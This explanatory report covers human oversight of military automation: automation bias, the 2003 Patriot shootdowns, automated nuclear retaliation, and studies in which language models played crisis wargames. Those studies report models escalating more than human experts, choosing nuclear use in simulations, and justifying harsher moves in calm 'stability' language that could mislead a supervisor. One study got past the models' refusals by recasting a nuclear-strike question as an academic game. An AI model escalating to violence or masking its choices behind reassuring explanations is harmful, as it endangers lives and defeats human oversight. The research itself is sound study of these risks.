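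Requiring the person and the machine to agree before a launch therefore protects best against both kinds of error, but it also lets more real missiles through. If the computer recognises 99 real missiles out of 100 and the officer wrongly rejects five of those, the battery engages only 94.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which people played governments in a future crisis in East Asia. Their armed forces had many autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to allow. Some chose more autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The RAND team also thought that crewed forces might deter an attack better than uncrewed ones.

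That game represented machines only through its rules, and the team didn't run a parallel game in which people made every decision. The result illustrates how a flash war might begin, but it can't show whether people alone would have done better.

Comparing people and machines directly requires them to play the same war game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early American attempt, in which the military replaced human players with computer models. Play became more "rational", and the use of nuclear weapons became more common. The 2024 study itself used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of human writing.

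The researchers first recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams. The game was set in a fictional 2026, with an American carrier group facing a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team advised the president and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia, and the team had to plan for China's response. The teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. The researchers then gave the same briefings to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and told each model to simulate a whole team of players and its discussion.

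GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o, the newest of the three, only nine. The differences did not all point towards violence. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also keener to let the AI weapon pick targets. Lamparth and colleagues also worked out how often a team acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what it had done in the first:

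| Players | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts were the most restrained group, but even the teams that began by de-escalating usually turned aggressive. With only 48 human teams, the gap between them and GPT-4 is within the margin of error. The experts also paid little attention to the AI weapon's accuracy, which a supervisor ought to care about. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and this made no significant difference to the human teams' decisions.

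People and models differed more in how they reached a decision. The experts argued, while the players simulated by the models made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the simulated players as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the models' choices. Replacing human advisers with such a model would remove the dissenter who sometimes talks the others out of a strike.

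The president's instructions were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though the last of them was to avoid escalation, perhaps because the model gave the first priority too much weight.

The experts and the models faced no consequences for escalating, because their choices in the first move had no effect on the second. The models were also instructed to imitate a human team. Lamparth and colleagues wrote in response to American military trials of language models, but testing a model as a planning aid is very different from letting it set the rules of engagement. They advise decision-makers to be cautious about using such models as direct substitutes for human recommendations.

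Newer models still escalate more than people do. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six of them the briefings from four crisis exercises that groups of MBA students in the United States had already played. Both groups chose economic, security and political actions from fixed menus, and the researchers graded each action for severity. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions. In the second, this fell to 16 to 33 per cent, and the models' choices became significantly more severe, while the students escalated moderately.

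Part of the fall in agreement may come from the choice of exercises. Models and MBA students agreed most in a wildfire exercise, which had only one round and so could not raise the second-round figures. Agreement with the students also doesn't prove good judgment. The models justified their choices mostly in the language of stability and cooperation, even as those choices became harsher. This is more worrying for anyone supervising such a system, because an officer who read only the explanations could easily miss the escalation.

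### When a language model has nuclear weapons

Much of the current concern about language models in a crisis goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Each of five models, all now long out of date, played eight invented countries for 14 turns. The countries could trade, negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another language model described the consequences. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models produced some.

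Three studies from 2026 tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in different nuclear scenarios. In the first, it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs. In the second, its behaviour depended on whether it had a deadline. In the third, it chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The model was the same each time, so most of the variation must come from the tasks the researchers set and the consequences of escalation.

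The study with the most launches is *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). A model advises a fictional country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the opponent and wins the game at once, with no possible retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians, but it does state that Alpha's leaders expect to "WIN". Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

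Escalation in this game carries no penalty and is always the winning move, so a launch shows that a model will follow the logic of a game to an appalling conclusion, but is much weaker evidence of what it would do if the other side could retaliate. Five of the nine models launched in at least two-thirds of runs under every condition, even when Alpha was going to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6, however, never launched in English unless Alpha was losing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs when Alpha was already winning, and in none when the prompt was in Japanese. A commander would be unlikely to expect the language of a prompt to affect whether a model launches.

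*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament in which escalation had drawbacks. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time among 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a random "accident" in the simulation turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

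The 95 per cent figure covers every move above a certain point on Payne's scale. Two of those moves are only threats to strike, so the figure for actual detonations may be somewhat lower.

Under the game's rules, the side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A threat against cities earned its full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. Refusing to make concessions may simply have been good strategy. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One described the premier of the weaker nuclear power as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in a scenario about fear of a first strike, both players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action".

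GPT-5.2 escalated far more readily when games had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one game out of six and lost every game against the other models, which learned that they could safely escalate against it. When it played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. Restraint kept the peace when both sides showed it, but one side's restraint alone encouraged the other to escalate, a problem that a cautious human leader would also face.

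Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as usable because they lack the fear that affected Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. Payne also considers the possibility that human restraint is weaker than it looks, since the world has had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found the lowest rates of nuclear use. Experts wrote 76 short escalation scenarios, and eight models recommended which of five responses a named country should make, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models had no opponent or score, and each scenario ended after one answer. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

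The results differ from Payne's partly because Jensen's team counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 choices. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each choice, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. A small risk in each answer can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. The rules and pressures of Payne's game probably explain much of the remaining gap between 47 and 95 per cent.

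None of the three studies gave people the same test. The closest human comparison comes from a different game, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues. As Schwartz and Horowitz report, the players were military officers, officials and academics from around the world. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. That is well above the rate in Jensen's questions, but the situations were too different for the comparison to show that people are more dangerous.

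No armed force is known to have given a language model any such decision. Payne writes that nobody proposes it, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. A model is more likely to draft options for a staff officer, and for that job its inconsistency may matter more than its average aggression. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore take very different advice to their commander.

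### Removing people to deter an attack

Restraint can also weaken deterrence. An enemy planning a nuclear attack may hope that the victim's leaders will hesitate to retaliate, or that they will be dead. If a machine is certain to retaliate, neither hope makes sense. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automated retaliation to a move in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

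The Soviet Perimeter system came closest to putting this idea into practice. It delegated the launch decision if it detected a nuclear explosion and the leadership was silent. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, it would first try to contact the General Staff and, if no reply came, fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack the United States. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an adversary who didn't know about it.

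Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a similar system for the United States in 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that a first strike might destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. An automated response, they argued, would restore an attacker's fear of retaliation.

Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to estimate how much credibility automation adds to a threat. In their scenario, Russia threatens NATO after invading Estonia. In the first experiment, 800 members of the British public thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat if a computer would launch the weapon than if Vladimir Putin would decide. Automation also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from about 11 to 20 per cent. For the second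 experiment, with about 1,060 people, the researchers removed a sentence saying that the computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to defy it.

The third experiment surveyed 117 members of parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether a computer or Putin was in charge, yet they were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or that backing down may have been easier to justify to voters.

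These results don't transfer easily to a system like Perimeter, which is meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack. The hypothetical Russian computer would launch if NATO used conventional missiles or strike aircraft, so the experiments tested an automated first use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation is already a more believable threat than first use, so automation can add less to its credibility. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real government might doubt that it was.

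Any added credibility has to outweigh the risk that the machine retaliates for an attack that never happened. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack if people control retaliation, *b* the smaller chance if a machine does, and *f* the yearly chance that the machine launches by mistake. If a real attack and a mistaken launch are equally disastrous, automation reduces the total danger only if

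*f* < *a* − *b*

Suppose automation halves the yearly chance of an attack on a state from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. For automation to reduce the overall risk, the machine must then launch by mistake less than once in 1,000 years on average. Experience alone could not prove this, because engineers would need about 3,000 years without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident of it. If the state's missiles can already survive a first strike and its enemies expect retaliation, automation barely lowers the chance of an attack, so it justifies hardly any risk of a mistaken launch.

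The size of *f* depends heavily on what triggers the machine. The false alarm that Petrov dismissed would not have triggered Perimeter, which required both signs of explosions on the ground and silence from the leadership. The computer in the Estonia scenario would act on early warning alone, the kind of evidence that was wrong in 1983. But a single nuclear accident might have met both of Perimeter's conditions if a conventional war had already cut the links to Moscow.

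Perimeter also left the last step to an officer in a bunker, who could have refused to launch. This made retaliation a little less certain, and it gave the officer a chance to consider whether the capital had been destroyed or had only lost its communications.

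## Can a human supervisor catch a machine's mistake in time?

An officer who checks the computer's decisions makes an air-defence battery much safer if they catch eight out of ten mistakes, but only slows it down if they catch none. At the border battery, having two minutes to decide helps only if the officer doubts the computer's identification of the target as a cruise missile. An officer can have the information, time, authority and technical means that meaningful control requires and still approve the launch because the computer has always been right before.

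### How people come to trust a machine too much

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an officer might overlook a cruise missile that the computer has labelled an airliner, and the missile hits the base. An error of commission, which is more likely to start a war, occurs when a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite having better evidence, such as when an officer fires at a patrol jet that the computer has labelled a threat even though its flight plan is on the desk.

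In a study published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had some participants do a monitoring task alone and gave others an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. As Horowitz recounts, the people without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events that it didn't report, and followed its advice even when their training and other, completely valid indicators contradicted it. They already had access to the right answer, so more information alone would not necessarily have helped. But the experiment only compared people with and without the aid, so it doesn't show that the aid would have done better unsupervised.

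A more reliable machine can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A hypothetical example suggests why. If the battery's computer mislabels one track in 1,000 and the officer reviews 20 a day, a mistake appears about once every 50 days. An officer who always agrees with the computer would look faultless for weeks and get almost no practice at disagreeing.

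### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

Most experiments on automation bias have had nothing to do with war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on a military task with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only city-dwellers.

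Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right.

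People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they already knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge with quiz questions, familiarity by whether people had heard or read about AI, and experience by whether they had written code or used AI applications. They then estimated how often people at each level would change their answer:

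| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a moderate background followed the AI most readily. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

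Changing an answer is not always a mistake, however. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from tossing a coin, and somebody who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI were right to change their answer only about half the time they did so, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background. Knowing about AI seems to help people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them warier.

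In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer correctly, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the survey group. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent.

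Military education may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the public's 52 per cent, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did.

The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high. If 702 people do five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, they produce about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 that the study counts. The study's count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was no advice to reject.

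An officer at a real console would find it harder to catch the machine's mistakes. The participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a battery's computer usually labels the track before the officer has judged it. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field such an unreliable machine. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

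### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can fire in two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many friendly aircraft and identifying targets is much less certain. But the Army came to trust the automatic mode after Patriot was used against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and by 2002 its official guidance made that mode the default.

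In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore had reason to think they were the target. They were looking at icons on a screen, which is how Patriot displays its computers' results, according to MIT Technology Review.

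The battery's crew had one independent check, identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio challenge. The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* recounts that the battery sent the challenge and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had failed. The blog flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a weaker source than the official inquiries, says the crew had about sixty seconds to decide and that the battery had just arrived and lacked full communications. The battery fired, and the missile killed both men on board the Tornado. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules for self-defence.

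Accounts differ on how much of this decision a person made. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that in some of that year's incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley would give this difference little weight because, in his experience, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

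After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But commanders had left the computers in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Under the new safeguard, a person had to give an order before a launcher could fire, but the officer either did not know or had forgotten that this order would trigger a launch.

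An Army board found that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this finding hindsight and doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

Between these two incidents, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. These forces were allies in the same campaign and wanted to avoid shooting at each other. Hostile forces would find it harder to resolve such confusion.

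According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking everything else in the sky had deteriorated. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy. According to SpaceNews, the panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the inability to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors.

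The Army then added another check on decisions to fire, began training crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them to question the computer's labels. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script.

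### Reviewing targets in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot crew has to decide quickly because a missile may be on its way. Officers choosing targets for a bombing campaign often have more time, so how carefully they review each target depends largely on the pace their commanders set.

Kahn and colleagues report that Israel used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports alleged that reviewers had only seconds to decide on each target that Lavender produced. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, based on a later *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. The use of these systems is well documented, but neither account establishes how long a typical review took.

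If Kahn and colleagues are right, more time might have changed less than critics suppose. A commander might tell reviewers to accept anyone whom the software rates as 90 per cent likely to be a combatant. If the ratings are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people with exactly that rating are not combatants. A reviewer who spends an hour on each file might spot some of them, but has no authority to apply a stricter standard to the rest. Even a reviewer with no automation bias could still approve some non-combatants, because the commander made the decisive judgment when setting the threshold.

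In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets from images and other data. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite a Bloomberg report, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped American forces attack thousands of targets quickly. In earlier use by an American army corps, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

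These figures describe how fast information travels and how few people it takes to handle it, but not how long anyone spent checking whether the software had identified a target correctly. Estimating that time also requires the number of reviewers. If 20 people each work 12 hours a day and together review 1,000 targets, they can give each target about 14 minutes if one person reviews it, but less than five minutes each if three people must agree. With 100 reviewers and the same number of targets, one person could spend over an hour on each. Five minutes may not be enough to discover that a suspected command post has become a neutral country's consulate, and a strike on it could widen the war.

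### From too much trust to too little

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. At first, people expect more than the technology can do, and automation bias is most likely. Accidents and disappointments then reduce their trust even as the technology improves, which creates a "trust gap". With enough experience, expectations match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. This is a conceptual model rather than a measured pattern, and Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, had no period of early excitement.

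Patriot's history fits the first two stages well. The Army trusted it too much after its success in 1991. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, forbade batteries to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to have no more missiles to fire at the troops Patriot was protecting. If it had, soldiers might have died because commanders no longer trusted a machine that was good at shooting down missiles despite its errors.

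Too little trust can also make a crisis more dangerous. A better warning algorithm might recognise a false alarm early and give leaders more time to think, but only if they trust it. Kahn and colleagues interpret the *Vincennes* disaster as a case in which the crew rejected correct information from their combat system.

Horowitz suggests that a little excess distrust of machines could be a useful hedge in detecting missile attacks, but this depends on what the machine reports. Doubting a report of an attack does little harm if the state could still retaliate later, whereas doubting a report that there is no attack could lead to war. A supervisor who wants to keep the peace should therefore demand much stronger evidence for firing than for holding fire.

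Operators can also lose calibration when the machine changes. Pilots had learned when to trust an earlier version of Boeing's 737, but Boeing introduced new flight-control software on the 737 Max without explaining it well to them. CSET links that software to a near miss and two crashes that killed 346 people. Armies that update their AI systems every few weeks could repeatedly put their operators in the same position.

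### What might help a supervisor

Training has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence is modest. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but nobody has isolated the effect of their training. The nine-country results suggest that a short introduction to AI could backfire by moving people from ignorance to the middling level of knowledge at which they trust it most. Hawley argues that Patriot training before 2003 was too short for such a complex system, and that crews practised set drills when they needed hard cases that would test their understanding of it.

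Teaching crews to doubt the machine doesn't remove the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft. CSET compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system, which has very similar automatic functions. The Navy assigns several sailors to identify a track and warns them that parts of the system may fail. Yet the *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship. In December 2024, another US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*.

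The evidence for displays that show uncertainty is indirect. In the aircraft test, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the matched public group treated the two almost the same. People with the right training may therefore use information about reliability that others ignore. But the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other, so the label didn't help the cadets to choose. Similarly, the usefulness of a percentage on a screen depends on how well it is calculated. More information can also overwhelm people. CSET notes that when an Air France airliner stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to see what was happening.

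The case for an independent second source rests mostly on logic and a few incidents. Petrov had such a source in 1983, when ground radar did not confirm the satellite warning. The Tornado case shows how such a check can mislead. Suppose that 500 friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every enemy missile, and that one friendly transponder in 100 is broken. Five friendly aircraft and one missile will then fail to answer the challenge, so a silent track is five times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. The computer's label may change those odds, but silence alone is not enough to identify an enemy. Even so, in a 1991 training manual quoted by CSET, the Navy told Aegis crews to assume that a silent contact was an enemy if time was short.

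Limits on the number of targets per reviewer have the least evidence behind them. The aircraft experiments gave everybody ten rounds, so they can't show whether people do worse on the hundredth. Some support comes from accidents in other fields. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with an obscure error message until the operator pressed a key to continue. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. A limit might prevent this kind of habit in a targeting cell, but in a mass drone attack it could let drones through.

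An army could find out where to set the limit by slipping known false targets into the reviewers' work and counting how many they reject as the pace rises. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, describes similar tests in other fields, in which researchers tested experts alongside AI that performed well, moderately or badly. The experts often struggled to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes.

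Such tests would be most useful before an army buys a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for certification at that stage because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's automatic mode supports this argument, since its all-or-nothing design left crews few points at which to intervene. The Defense Science Board, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, called this problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had properly fixed it.

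### Is a nominal supervisor worse than none?

If supervisors often fail to notice mistakes, their presence might do harm by making everyone else feel safe. Kahn (2025) warns of this false sense of security in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Hawley saw officials and developers insist that Patriot met the requirement for "positive human control", even when that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

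A supervisor who approves everything lets through the same shots that the machine would have fired alone, so on any single track the supervisor is useless but not harmful. The harm comes from what other people do because the supervisor is there. A commander may leave the battery switched on for longer, or place it closer to an airline route. Let *c* be the share of the machine's mistakes that the supervisor catches, and suppose that the supervisor's presence leads commanders to expose *k* times as many harmless aircraft to the machine. The supervisor then makes matters worse if

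*k* > 1 / (1 − *c*)

A supervisor who catches 80 per cent of mistakes reduces the number of wrongful shots as long as exposure grows less than fivefold. If the supervisor catches only 10 per cent, an increase in exposure of about 11 per cent cancels the benefit. The objection is therefore much stronger when supervision is weak, and commanders who have never measured *c*, the share of mistakes caught, don't know whether theirs is. Until they measure *c*, they should keep the limits they would set for an unattended machine. At the border battery, the 15-kilometre limit would stay in force even with an officer at the console.

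For some tasks, it is better to openly take the person out of the sequence. Kahn gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely. But catapult launches are much alike, and engineers can test the computer on thousands of them. An unidentified aircraft on a tense border may be unlike anything in the machine's tests, so a capable supervisor is worth having there.

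A supervisor in name only can also make a crisis worse. If a government has announced that an officer approves every launch, it can't easily blame the computer when a missile battery shoots down a neighbour's patrol jet. The neighbour has been told that a person decided to fire, so it has more reason to treat an accident as an attack.

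## When does a defender have too little time for a human decision?

The officer at the border battery had about two minutes to decide, which is a long time in air defence. A tank crew has a fraction of a second to stop an anti-tank missile, too little for a person to approve the shot, however good their training or display. How long a defender has depends on how far away the sensors detect the threat, how fast it moves and how many others arrive with it. The illustrative calculations below for a ship and a base use round numbers and don't describe any real ship or battle.

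### One missile just above the waves

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is quite close. By Pythagoras's theorem, the horizon of a radar at height *h* is about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends the beam slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by making *R* a third larger than it really is, according to RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from an electronic warfare handbook. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12 × √*h*. The missile's height *m* extends the distance in the same way, so the full formula, which RF Essentials sets out, is

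*d* = 4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*)

A radar 20 metres above the sea can therefore see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to turn the first echoes into a reliable track, and its interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile. The rest is available for a decision:

| Illustration | Missile at 680 m/s | Missile at 270 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 41 s | 102 s |
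| Left for a decision | 16 s | 77 s |
| Left if the interceptor must hit 3 km from the ship | 11 s | 66 s |
| Left if the ship wants time for a second shot after a miss | under 1 s | 62 s |

The last two rows each adjust the second row separately. Against the faster missile, the ship has time for a human decision or a second shot, but hardly enough for both.

Sixteen seconds is short, but a crew may still be able to make a decision in that time. The American destroyer USS *Carney* spent months defending ships in the Red Sea against the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), its captain says the crew took between nine and 20 seconds "from start to finish". In that time they had to work out whether the missile was heading for them and within reach, and check that nobody was on deck. Ballistic missiles arrive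 from high above the horizon, so the radar problem is different from the one in the illustration. The captain's figure also seems to include detection, so it should be compared with the illustration's full 26 seconds. On that reading, a crew as quick as the *Carney*'s would have about six seconds to spare at its slowest.

That crew already knew it was under attack and where the missiles would come from. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), one officer says that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognise by its origin and speed. Drones are much harder to recognise because they "just act like airplanes", and an aeroplane may be friendly.

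The fastest threats tend to leave the least time for a decision but also to need the least thought, because hardly any crewed aircraft flies five metres above the sea at twice the speed of sound. A ship could limit its automatic mode to objects that are very fast, very low and heading straight for it, and require a person's approval for everything slower. The officer would then have over a minute to assess a patrol jet flying at 250 metres a second. The rule fails when a slow object appears late. A subsonic missile that comes out from behind a headland eight kilometres away leaves the officer about five seconds, and on radar it may look just like a jet.

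Navies can also gain time by placing radar higher. Doubling the height of the ship's radar adds only 11 seconds against the faster missile, but a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres for the same missile, which would give the officer more than five minutes. That time is an upper limit because, according to RF Cafe, most aircraft radars are too weak to detect small objects that far away, and the ship would need the aircraft's data to guide its interceptor. Still, when a navy says it has no time for human approval, the reason may be that it has no aircraft on patrol.

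### A hundred drones and three supervisors

Speed is less of a problem with small drones than numbers. Suppose 100 drones approach a base together at 50 metres a second, and the defenders first see them at 10 kilometres. They arrive in 200 seconds. If *s* supervisors each need *a* seconds per approval and have *T* seconds in all, they can approve

*n* = *sT*/*a*

shots. Three supervisors who take 10 seconds each can approve 60, so 40 drones get through even if every shot hits. (Some of the 60 approvals will also come too late for an interceptor to reach its target.) To approve all 100, the base needs five supervisors, or approvals in six seconds, or a sensor that sees the drones from about 17 kilometres.

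If a friendly helicopter were also flying home among the drones, the commander could require approval of each shot, let an officer authorize fire on the whole wave, or delegate firing decisions within limits and keep a veto.

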